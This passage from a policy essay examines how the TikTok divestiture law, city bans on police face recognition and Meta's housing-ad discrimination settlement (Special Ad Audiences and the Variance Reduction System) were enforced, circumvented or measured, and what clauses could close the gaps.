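ByteDance could lift the ban through a "qualified divestiture", a sale or similar deal that ends a foreign adversary's control of the app. The deal must also rule out any "operational relationship" between TikTok's American business and its former foreign-controlled affiliates, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. The President decides whether a deal qualifies.

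### A year of delayed enforcement

The ban took effect on 19 January 2025. The Act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the President certified a path to a sale, significant progress and binding agreements. President Trump instead ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law. The White House's *Executive Order 14352—Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025) lists four such orders and adds a final pause of 120 days. Together, the orders and the pause delayed enforcement for just over a year. Senator Ed Markey, who had opposed the Act, called the delays illegal.

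No one but the Attorney General could easily enforce the Act. It assigns investigation and enforcement to that office, and the September order treats enforcement attempts by states or private parties as an encroachment on presidential power. The order also directed the Attorney General to tell service providers in writing that they had not broken the law and faced no liability.

The same order declared the planned joint venture a qualified divestiture, provided the parties signed the final agreements. Under the Act, challengers have 90 days from a determination to go to court. If that period began with the order, it ended on 24 December 2025, almost a month before the joint venture existed.

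### What the joint venture changed

The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, began on 23 January 2026, the last day of the final pause. The division of roles below comes from Silver Lake's announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, and a letter from Markey (2026) to the company's chief executive.

| Point | Joint venture | ByteDance and TikTok's global business |
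| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX hold 15% each, and other investors about 35% | ByteDance holds 19.9%; TikTok's global chief executive has one of seven board seats |
| User data | Responsible for US data, which it keeps in Oracle's American cloud | No public account of what data, if any, flow back |
| Recommendation algorithm | Retrains, tests and updates it on US user data; reviews the code with Oracle | Licenses the algorithm to the joint venture |
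| Content moderation | Makes the decisions | No announced role |
| Commerce | Little announced role | Runs advertising, e-commerce, marketing and the connection to the global app |

Ownership changed the most, although ByteDance's stake is only a tenth of a percentage point below the limit. Fortune (2026) noted that the arrangement closely resembles one ByteDance proposed years earlier and will keep earning the company meaningful revenue.

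The change in data handling is harder to judge. The announcement promises outside audits and storage in the United States, but where data is stored does not determine who can read it remotely. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026), a study of privacy policies, found that TikTok's 2024 policy let other companies in its corporate group see user data only "as needed". The 2026 version dropped that limit. Dropping it weakens a written safeguard but is not evidence that anyone looked at more data.

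The biggest dispute is over the algorithm. The executive order concluded that the joint venture would control it and that no forbidden relationship would remain. Markey argues that the licence is the kind of relationship Congress wanted to prohibit. Who is right depends on terms that the companies had not published when he wrote in May. If ByteDance handed over a copy of the code once and has had no further role, the deal could plausibly satisfy the Act. If ByteDance engineers keep supplying updates, it is hard to see how that would not count as "cooperation" under the Act.

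Retraining would not settle this question. A recommendation model learns from records of what people watch, so new data can change its rankings while the code stays the same. Markey asked whether the company would retrain the whole core system or only parts of it, and on which data. He also cited a Justice Department official's 2024 statement that TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, which Oracle thought would take three years to review. The official added that even a full review could not guarantee benign use.

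No published study appears to have compared American users' feeds before and after the change. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites an earlier audit that found a skew towards Republican content during the 2024 presidential race. Repeating that audit with the same method would give a rough comparison. But the paper also cites research showing that TikTok audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings soon go out of date, so a difference between the two audits might have little to do with the new owners.

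Users may well have noticed no change. Domino Theory, a news site, reported that they did not have to download a new app, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) had promised them the "same global TikTok experience". The law could have worked even if the feed stayed the same. In a Supreme Court brief, the U.S. government (2025) said that TikTok could show exactly the same content after a sale, because the Act's target was foreign control. To judge whether that control ended, an inspector would need the licence, records of who writes each update and a log of data leaving the joint venture.

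### Drafting the next clause

A successor clause needs a test for what counts as a successor and someone to apply it. A separate law bans TikTok on US government devices, along with any successor app from ByteDance or "an entity owned by" ByteDance. In 2026 government lawyers concluded that officials could use the app again. Masnick (2026), in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again*, argues that the plain text still bans it because ByteDance keeps a significant stake. Congress could have avoided much of this argument by stating a percentage, as it did in the 2024 Act, though owners can then structure a deal to fall just below it. A statute could instead count a system as a successor if it uses mostly the same data for the same decision, whoever owns it. That test is harder to apply to products that change as quickly as AI models.

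An exemption from a ban should preserve the banned system's safeguards. Congress could have made the TIA exemption conditional on ARDA continuing the audit trails and the privacy research, applied the limits to testing as well as deployment, and given the exemption an end date.

Some secrecy is reasonable in intelligence work, but the 2024 Act shows that a law can require a public report alongside a classified annex. The Act requires that report only when a President adds an app to the ban, not when he releases one, which is when the public most needs to know what the owner has kept. For TIA, an independent inspector could have compared the exempt projects with the cancelled ones and published how many matched, without describing them.

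Leaving enforcement to the executive is risky if the executive wants to keep the system. Congress could let another body bring a case, or start the period for challenges when a deal closes and its terms are available. But stricter enforcement could also shut down a service that many people use. Markey opposed the 2024 Act because he thought complying with its goals would force TikTok to close in the United States. If he was right, a court that strictly applied the ban on cooperation would have taken the app away from 170 million people, and few politicians seemed willing to defend that result once the deadline arrived.

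## Covering other routes to the same tool

US cities that banned police face recognition prohibited the technique itself, so renaming a product would not get around the ban. But a city can bind only its own departments, and the police in the next town may still have the tool. In a Washington Post investigation, MacMillan (2024) cited a trade group's count of 21 cities and counties with bans, plus the state of Vermont, and found that officers in two of the largest cities had asked neighbouring police for help.

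### What the bans forbid

San Francisco's ban covers the software's results as well as the software itself. The first version, which the Tenth Amendment Center quotes, did not mention whose equipment produced the results. The text the City and County of San Francisco now publishes adds "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, the added words could let officers use a match that another police force found on its own computer.

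The ordinance probably covers matches from outside sources too. It excuses a department that receives a match by accident, as long as the department did not ask for the match and logs it in an annual report. This excuse would have little purpose if outside matches were lawful anyway. The police also read the ban broadly. In January 2021 they told officers that it covered results from "non-city entities".

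Banning a technique also banned ordinary equipment that included it. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) therefore let departments keep products whose built-in face recognition they could not delete, provided they needed the products for other work and did not use the feature.

As part of a wider statement on policing, the Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) bars the city from using face recognition, or information obtained from it, for criminal investigation, law enforcement or surveillance. The police can ask the city manager for approval if they see an imminent danger, and the city must then report the details to the council and the public. Because the ban applies to use, an officer who asks another force to run a search might not break it until he acts on the result.

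Other cities left the route through outside agencies open, some knowingly. In 2021, The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 bans. Officials in six of the cities said police could still get results from elsewhere. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology that another government body runs. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could accept results from businesses, while police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said they could accept them from other agencies but not businesses.

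In nearby Northampton, the police chief thought both sources were allowed. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, disagreed, because the law there forbids spending any resources on face recognition, including staff time. Neither reading of the law shows how often police used the gaps.

Berkeley, California, has one of the stricter rules. The City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) requires city staff to destroy any result they receive without requesting it.

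| City | Results that police request from another agency | Results that arrive unasked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley | Prohibited | Staff must destroy them and may not use them |
| San Francisco | Prohibited | Excused if accidental and logged |
| Austin | Use prohibited, except in imminent danger | The city manager must approve and report them |
| Pittsburgh | Allowed from other governments' systems | Allowed from other governments' systems |

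### Searches after the bans

In a letter to the city's legislators, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) described four requests by two officers. One request covered photos from two crimes, which explains why MacMillan counts five searches.

In May 2020 one officer sent photos from two robberies and an assault to a fusion centre, a joint office where federal, state and local police share information. In June 2021 another officer asked the fusion centre, and then the police in Daly City, to identify a stabbing suspect. None of the searches produced a match. A San Francisco officer later recognised the stabbing suspect from an alert, and prosecutors charged the suspect.

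The department held its first training on the ordinance in September 2020, 14 months after the ban took effect, so the first officer may not have known the rule. But the second made his requests nearly five months after the department had sent every officer a written bulletin about it. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests broke the ordinance. The department faced no consequences from the city, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

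The five searches do not include matches the police received without requesting them. In 2020 the San Francisco police sent neighbouring agencies a bulletin with a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), a fusion centre, ran the photo through its software and sent back a name. The police said several officers had already recognised the man. NCRIC's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the centre runs a face search whenever it gets an identification request.

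If so, any bulletin that reaches NCRIC can lead to a search that nobody in San Francisco explicitly asked for. The stabbing case alone involved three alerts. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, told MacMillan he had seen evidence that the police commonly got results this way. The police spokesman called that an "outlandish conspiracy theory". A count of the San Francisco bulletins that NCRIC searched would help settle the dispute.

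Austin's searches were more productive. MacMillan found at least 13 between May 2022 and January 2024, most of them by one officer in Leander, a suburb with a contract for Clearview AI's face database. Austin officers had explicitly asked for at least six, and it was unclear whether anyone had asked for the other seven. Some searches appear to have found the right person, and one detective replied to a set of photos with "That's him!" Another search linked a man to an armed robbery. He says he is innocent, but prosecutors point to a matching hand tattoo.

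Clearview forbids police customers to share their access, but the Leander officer sometimes pasted the results into emails. The Austin police said nobody in the department or the city had authorised the searches, and they opened a review.

### Whether a leaky ban still cut use

Neither city has a good baseline. The San Francisco police ran a trial of face recognition between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it when the ban passed, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. The five searches could therefore be a large drop from the trial years or a small rise from zero.

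Austin police told MuckRock in 2019 that they did not use face recognition or have access to it, and the area's own fusion centre did not offer it. If these statements are accurate, known use rose after the ban. But a press officer may not have known what individual detectives were asking friends in other forces to do, and the later searches were also unauthorised.

Both counts are also minimums. The San Francisco figure comes from the police department, and the Austin figure comes from records requests and leaks. Investigators rarely mention face recognition in police reports, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it. The San Francisco department's website lists a face recognition addendum for 2022 but none for 2023 or 2024. The requests may have stopped or gone unrecorded.

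Low use does not prove that a ban worked, because some police forces hardly use facial recognition even where it is legal. Virginia's state police are allowed to use it, but they reported no queries for 2022 (Virginia State Police, 2024), and their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) also give totals of zero.

The bans probably kept use lower than if each department had bought its own licence. An Austin detective had to find a willing officer in another town, and the known searches averaged about one every six or seven weeks. Better evidence could come from NCRIC, which serves many forces in its region. If it published how many face searches it ran for each force before and after 2019, readers could compare San Francisco with neighbours that never had a ban.

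### Virginia's restriction and its replacement

Virginia lifted its restriction after a year, which left little time to measure its effect. A 2021 law stopped local and campus police from buying or using face recognition without express authorisation, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. The law did not apply to the state police, who had their own image system (APB's *Virginia lawmakers lift ban on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022)). Legislators voted to replace the law eight months after it took effect (Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022)).

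Since July 2022, Virginia police have been allowed to use face recognition to identify people they reasonably suspect of a crime, victims, witnesses and unidentified bodies. They may not use it for surveillance or monitoring, according to WTVR (2022). The software must score at least 98% for accuracy in an evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Plural's *SB 741* (2022).

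Each force in Virginia that uses the technology must adopt the state police's model policy or write one at least as strict, and must publish annual figures. According to the summary in LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022), the model policy must also cover local forces' requests for help from the state police. Virginia thus requires a policy for the kind of request that officers in San Francisco and Austin had made without permission.

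The new law won votes from 31 Republicans and 23 Democrats in the lower house, and from every member of the Legislative Black Caucus in the senate, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The association, a trade group, calls it the country's most stringent law regulating police use of the technology.

Virginia's new law re-authorised police use of facial recognition and added safeguards, but it may have had little effect on policing. The state police still report no searches. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025), an official review of the law's results, has a section on why agencies did not use the technology, which suggests that other agencies did not use it either.

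### A private camera network in New Orleans

New Orleans police had used face recognition since at least 2018, according to Mills's *New Orleans Police Continue Using Facial Recognition Despite City Restrictions* (2025). The city council banned it in 2020 but partly reversed the ban in July 2022, when violent crime was at a level not seen since Hurricane Katrina, SDM reported. The council voted four to two to let police request face recognition when investigating violent crimes (Police Magazine, 2022). According to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), police had already been using it for years without permission.

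By then a nonprofit called Project NOLA was offering a more intrusive service. It runs a network of more than 5,000 cameras, about 200 of which can recognise faces (Schirm, 2025). ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* describes how the software looked for wanted people among passers-by and an app gave officers the name and location of a possible match. Like the police cameras that Ed Bridges challenged in South Wales, the network scans everyone who walks past. Bolts reported that Project NOLA itself buys the cameras, keeps the list of suspects and monitors the footage. Public-records laws do not apply to it (Biometric Update).

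Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the city's law allowed some face recognition but not live recognition by an outside body. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025 and asked the council to loosen the rules. A draft ordinance would have authorised the system (Agaro, 2025, in *Project Dystopia*), but the council repeatedly postponed the vote and had not decided by late September.

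In 2026 the ACLU reported, based on emails an activist had obtained, that officers still appeared to be using live face recognition. It said the programme violated city law, so the council had apparently not legalised it by then.

Project NOLA's live system dates from 2022, the year the council loosened the ban, so the timing does not suggest that the ban drove police to it. Police could soon search a suspect's photo lawfully in violent cases, but the private network also scanned constantly for them, without a request for each search. The private operator therefore seems to have expanded the practice rather than preserved what the ban had stopped. Supporters say the network helped police find fugitives and close major cases.

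### What it costs to close each route

Berkeley's rule on unsolicited results puts investigators in a difficult position. Sena told MacMillan that if his centre identified a possible murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it". A Berkeley detective who opened an email naming the suspect would have to delete it and carry on as if he had not read the name. Deleting the match could also hurt a defendant if the match pointed to someone else. A city could instead have an official outside the investigation seal the result and keep it for the court.

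An easier step would be to require police to tell other agencies, in every bulletin, not to run a face search. Police would still receive tips from people who recognised the suspect, which is how San Francisco police found the man in the stabbing case.

Shared databases are harder to give up. The FBI's system held about 411 million photos when San Francisco passed its ban, according to Fortune (2019). Under a ban without an exemption like Pittsburgh's, city detectives could not use a match from that system even in a joint investigation. An official in Alameda, California, gave the example of a crime spree that involved the FBI. Cities can allow emergency use with approval and a public report, as Austin does, but officers may ignore the procedure. None of Austin's 13 known searches had the city's authorisation. Losing these matches also has a benefit, because face recognition contributed to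 the wrongful arrests of at least seven Americans, six of them Black.

A clause in San Francisco's ordinance is a useful model for covering private networks. It requires legislators' approval for any agreement, even an oral one, under which an outsider regularly supplies a city department with surveillance data. Such a rule would cover an informal arrangement like Project NOLA's without stopping a shopkeeper from handing over one video. The Austin City Council's draft *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), on the agenda that February, would similarly require council approval for agreements to share surveillance technology or its results.

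Portland, Oregon, went further and banned face recognition in shops, restaurants and other private premises open to the public. Bankers there had asked for an exemption so that they could give police evidence about robberies, which shows that a ban on private use can limit the evidence available to police.

Reporting duties interfere little with investigations, because officers file the report after the search. But San Francisco's legislators received the police account almost three years after the first request, and they could read only what the department chose to include. A city could require officers to copy an independent auditor on every request for outside help identifying a face. The auditor could then compare those requests with the bulletins and the annual report.

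San Francisco residents can sue if the city does not correct a violation within 30 days of receiving notice, and the city must pay their legal fees if they win. Secure Justice, a nonprofit whose director helped draft the ordinance, sued in July 2024 over the outside searches and 42 missing policies for other equipment, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. The case was still going in autumn 2025, when city supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed ending the fee awards, saying the clause had encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits", The Voice of San Francisco reported.

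The digital-rights group EFF replied that residents usually need a lawyer to enforce the law. Its argument about fees is persuasive because losing plaintiffs do not receive them, although the city still has to pay to defend itself. EFF and the ACLU had lost an earlier case over police use of cameras at protests. In July 2026 the supervisors were due to consider a large bill that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology (Bultman, 2026, *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*).

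The 30-day period also suits violations a department can fix in that time, such as a missing policy, better than those it cannot undo, such as a search. If the department promises better training, as the police did in San Francisco, the two sides may argue over whether that counts as a correction.

Excluding evidence would remove much of the incentive to ask another force for a search. A city council probably cannot bind state criminal courts, so the rule would have to come from the state legislature. It would also have to require disclosure of searches to defendants, who otherwise may never learn of them. Exclusion does the most harm when the match is correct, because a violent offender could go free. An exception for suspects whom police identified independently would reduce that harm, but it would also reward officers for claiming that a colleague had recognised the face. To rely on the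 exception, police should have to show a dated record of who recognised the suspect, made before anyone in the department saw the search result.

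## Setting a measured outcome instead of removing a tool

A ban needs many clauses to close every route to a forbidden tool, and regulators may care less about the tool than about its results. They can instead set an outcome requirement, which lets a company choose its own software but limits a measured result. Facebook's housing ads have been subject to both kinds of remedy. A 2019 settlement removed sensitive data from one advertising tool. A 2022 settlement ended that tool and limited how much the audience that sees a housing ad may differ from the audience eligible to see it. Researchers tested both remedies by running real ads.

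### The same audience from fewer inputs

An advertiser who wants more customers like its current ones can upload a list of them to Facebook. The Lookalike Audiences tool found qualities the people on the list shared and built a much larger audience of similar users, at least 2.3 million in the United States. If a landlord's tenants were mostly white, the tool could produce a mostly white audience without the landlord mentioning race.

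The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook under the federal Fair Housing Act in March 2018. In a settlement a year later, Facebook agreed to change the tool for housing, job and credit ads. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, worked the same way but did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, interests or zip code.

Facebook kept the old tool for other ads, so outsiders could compare the two. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) did so in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*, using deliberately skewed lists. To study gender, they drew seven lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, ranging from no men to all men. They gave each list to both tools and showed the resulting audiences the same neutral ad, for Google's search page.

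With the all-women list, the Lookalike ad went to 96.1% women and the Special Ad version to 91.2%. With the all-men list, the Lookalike ad went to over 99% men and the Special Ad version to over 95%. The two tools also produced audiences of similar ages from lists limited to a single age bracket. The largest difference was for people aged 65 and over, where the Special Ad audience was up to six years younger on average.

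Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers built audiences from lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina, where voter records include race. They then used Facebook's audience size estimates to work out how much of two separate reference groups, each drawn from 900,000 voters of one race, fell inside each audience.

| Source list | Tool | Share of Black reference group included | Share of white reference group included |
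| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

With the list of Black voters, the Lookalike audience included 3.8 times as large a share of the Black group as of the white group, and the Special Ad audience included 5.1 times as large a share. The researchers call these results suggestive, because most people in each audience were not in the North Carolina records. But when they repeated the test with other random lists, the new tool was still at least as skewed by race as the old one.

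They also tried the tool as an employer might. They uploaded 12 million made-up email addresses ending in "@fb.com", about 11,000 of which matched real accounts, and asked for people similar to Facebook's staff. Men made up 88% of the people shown a generic job ad aimed at the resulting Special Ad audience, compared with 54% for an audience based on random phone numbers. Facebook reported that 63% of its employees were men, so the ad's audience was considerably more male than its workforce. The test covered only one employer, and the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

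The tool could reproduce gender without using it because other data about a person carry much of the same information, and removing eight of thousands of inputs leaves plenty of substitutes. The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement, which it had apparently carried out as written. On the before-and-after test, the tool selected mostly the same people despite the changed inputs, which comes close to relabelling in effect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) describes the modified Lookalike tool as "now called the Special Ad Audience tool".

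Changing the audience tool would not have corrected a second source of skew, which was how Facebook delivered the ads. After an advertiser chooses an audience, Facebook decides which members see the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. Sapiezynski and colleagues sent three job ads to the same audience, which was based on random users. Men made up 54% of the people shown the generic ad, 66% of those shown an ad for artificial intelligence jobs, and 28% of those shown an ad for supermarket jobs.

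### A settlement with the numbers left blank

The federal housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, and the case passed to the Justice Department. The Justice Department sued the company, by then called Meta, on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time.

Under the settlement, Meta had to stop using Lookalike and Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to narrow differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people Meta showed it to.

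The settlement did not set how narrow the gap had to be. Meta would develop the system, report to the government each month and then negotiate targets. If the two sides could not agree, the whole settlement would be void. They agreed in January 2023, after the court gave them a short extension.

The threat of losing the settlement gave both sides a reason to compromise. But because they negotiated the targets after Meta had built and tested the system, the targets probably reflect what the system could do more than a judgment about how much skew is acceptable.

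### How the system adjusts an auction

Each time there is space to show someone an ad, Meta runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The action rate is the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta chooses the bids.

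Suppose a landlord's ad has a bid of $5, an action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 5 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.15, so it loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.16. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, raising it to $6, the total value becomes 0.17 and the landlord's ad wins. VRS can also lower the bid for people in a group that has already seen the ad too often.

VRS starts measuring once an ad is running. A machine-learning module uses the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad to predict whether a higher or lower bid would narrow the gap. The module does not receive the person's race or gender. It presumably works because other data can act as proxies for race and gender, which is also why Special Ad Audiences failed.

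The gap itself is called the variance, although it is not the variance of ordinary statistics:

Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

The shares are of impressions, meaning the number of times an ad appears on someone's screen. In an invented example, an ad is delivered like this:

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
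| White | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Black | 15% | 28% | 13 points |
| Hispanic | 17% | 15% | 2 points |
| Other | 8% | 7% | 1 point |

The differences add up to 26 points, and the variance is half of that, 13%, because the sum counts each misplaced impression twice. If the ad had 10,000 impressions, Meta would have had to show 1,300 of them to people in other groups to match the eligible shares.

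The eligible share covers everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. Heavy users count for more because the formula weights people by how many ads they saw. An ad can have zero variance and still reach a very lopsided audience if the advertiser's criteria select a lopsided group. The settlement therefore kept separate limits on targeting, and Meta must give the government 30 days to object before adding a targeting option for housing ads.

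### The targets and the reviewer

The targets are for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. Meta had to meet the final targets by the end of 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The results below, for May to August 2024, come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid as outside reviewer, with the government's consent.

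| Limit on variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every test. The targets had also become stricter over time. In the first reporting period, only 72.2% of the larger ads had to be within 10% for race, and 77.2% were, according to Guidehouse.

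Guidehouse recalculated these results from the impression counts Meta gave it for each ad and got exactly the same figures. That mostly confirms Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse could not get user-level data for the real ads, so it also ran invented data on almost 10 million users through Meta's process. Its counts of users in each racial group differed from Meta's by at most about 0.02%.

The reviews did find some problems. In its previous report, from June 2024, Guidehouse noted that Meta had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also tagged as job or credit ads. A fault had also made some of Meta's samples of eligible users too small. Neither problem was large enough to turn a pass into a failure.

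Race is the weakest part of the measurement. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates it from surname and zip code, and assigns someone to a group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. When Guidehouse tried a 60% cut-off on its invented data, coverage rose at some limits and fell at others, by up to about two percentage points. In early 2024 Meta passed one of the race targets by only 1.3 points. A similar shift in the real data would not have made Meta fail, but the margins were thin enough for the choice of cut-off to matter.

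A drawback of outcome requirements in general is that a company cannot limit a gap between groups unless it has some way to tell who belongs to which group. In 2019 Facebook stopped using zip codes to choose audiences, and four years later it needed them to find out whether its ads were reaching people of different races.

Guidehouse could not independently verify the impression counts. Imana and colleagues point out that the firm had no access to Meta's internal systems, ran no test ads and received no information about costs. Meta also adds random noise to its counts to protect privacy. Its public documents do not give the amount, so if an outsider found a discrepancy, Meta could attribute it to the noise.

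### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues ran their own test by buying each ad twice, once with VRS and once without. Meta switches the system on when an advertiser declares an ad to be about housing. Meta may reject a real housing ad that lacks the declaration, so the researchers used ads for other things (a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product) and declared one copy of each as housing. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget.

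The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers ran each of the six ads on three audiences to measure gender and on three to measure race, which made 36 pairs.

VRS reduced the racial gap. The variance was above 10% in all 18 race tests without VRS, but below 10% in all 18 with it and below 5% in 15. Gender needed less correction because the variance was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without VRS.

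One step in the method favours VRS. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that had VRS. Those ads were therefore bound to cluster around the estimate. However, the estimate was 42% Black, close to the 43% the researchers found when they checked how many people on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts, so the method is unlikely to have created the whole effect.

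The ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. With a fixed budget, a landlord would reach a more balanced but smaller audience.

Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads but had not agreed to any targets for them. To see whether it worked as well there, the researchers ran the hair-product ad under each label on three audiences. When it was labeled a housing ad, 43% to 44% of the people who saw it were Black. When it was labeled a job or credit ad, 55% to 60% were, not far below the 60% to 65% without VRS, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit set for housing ads. One product and three audiences are limited evidence, but the difference suggests that the binding targets mattered more than the software.

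### Passing the test without helping anyone

Meta can meet the targets in several ways without giving more people a fair chance to see an ad. The simplest is possible because the variance is calculated from impressions, not people. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, and Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to the same woman, both groups have equal impressions and the variance is zero, although only one woman has seen the ad.

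Meta can also comply by levelling down, which means showing the ad less to the group that was getting more of it without showing it more to anyone else. The targets set no minimum for total delivery. In four of the six comparisons in the hair-product tests, both groups measured (Black and white users, or men and women) saw less of the ad than they would have without VRS.

A third weakness is that every ad counts equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. The race target lets 19% of the larger ads exceed the 10% limit, and Meta could choose which ones. Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, because Meta publishes impression figures for those, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target while leaving almost four-fifths of impressions uncorrected.

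Imana and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not claim that Meta has done it. Guidehouse was in a good position to check, because it already received the impression count and variance for each ad. It could have published the share of all impressions that came from ads within the limits.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, adds that the targets do not cover combinations of race and gender. Suppose the eligible audience is split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. An ad that Meta shows only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, has zero variance on the race and gender tests, even though no Black women or white men see it. The targets also leave out disability, national origin and other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects.

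### Splitting the budget

Balancing delivery might unavoidably reduce reach to some extent. To test this, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and gender, and compared the result with a single $20 campaign under VRS.

In the large majority of another 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people at a lower cost per person. This held for Black, white, male and female users. A split budget is also easier to explain to advertisers, who never see how VRS changes their bids.

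Budget-splitting has problems of its own. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal delivery, because some groups cost more to reach. Most advertisers do not know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budget using its own estimates. Splitting by more characteristics would quickly multiply the number of campaigns, and a small advertiser might not be able to afford them all. The researchers present budget-splitting as evidence that Meta could do better, not as a finished design.

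The comparison is still useful for anyone drafting an outcome requirement. A company that can choose its own method is free to find a cheap one, but it has little reason to look for one if its customers bear the cost. Meta, for example, pays nothing extra when an ad reaches fewer people for the same $20.

### After oversight ended

The settlement was due to last four years, until 27 June 2026. The order binding Meta and the court's power to enforce it applied only for that term. The text does not require Meta to keep VRS running afterwards, and the ban on using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads was part of the same temporary order.

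It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system or whether the government tried to extend the settlement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reproduces the court docket, which had no entries after January 2023 when the site last updated it in November 2025. Apparently, neither side had asked the court by then to end the settlement early or extend it.

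The public record of compliance stops even earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last dated October 2024 and updated that December. Meta owed a report every four months, so there should have been about five more. The department last updated the page in January 2025, and later reports may exist that aren't listed there.

The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's ads even if Meta has switched VRS off. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations expired with the settlement. But the government permanently gave up its claims from before June 2022, so a new case would have to start from new evidence.

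Meta used the same system for job and credit ads without binding targets, and it barely changed who saw the test ad, which gives some reason for doubt. Housing ads may now lack binding targets too.

An outsider could investigate this fairly cheaply, since the 18 race pairs in the 2025 study cost at most $720 in advertising. Repeating them now would show whether declaring an ad as a housing ad still changes who sees it.

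### Choosing what to measure

Even with inputs removed, Special Ad Audiences reproduced most of the skew in an advertiser's list, and Facebook's delivery system could add more. A limit on who finally sees the ad applies to skew from delivery whatever data or software causes it, so Meta could not comply simply by changing the inputs, and outsiders had a number to check.

But the metric in this case was a share of impressions, and Meta could improve it while fewer people saw housing ads. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the different people reached in each group and setting separate targets for small and large campaigns. Ebadolahi adds that advertisers should be able to see what compliance costs them, and that independent auditors should get enough data to check the system.

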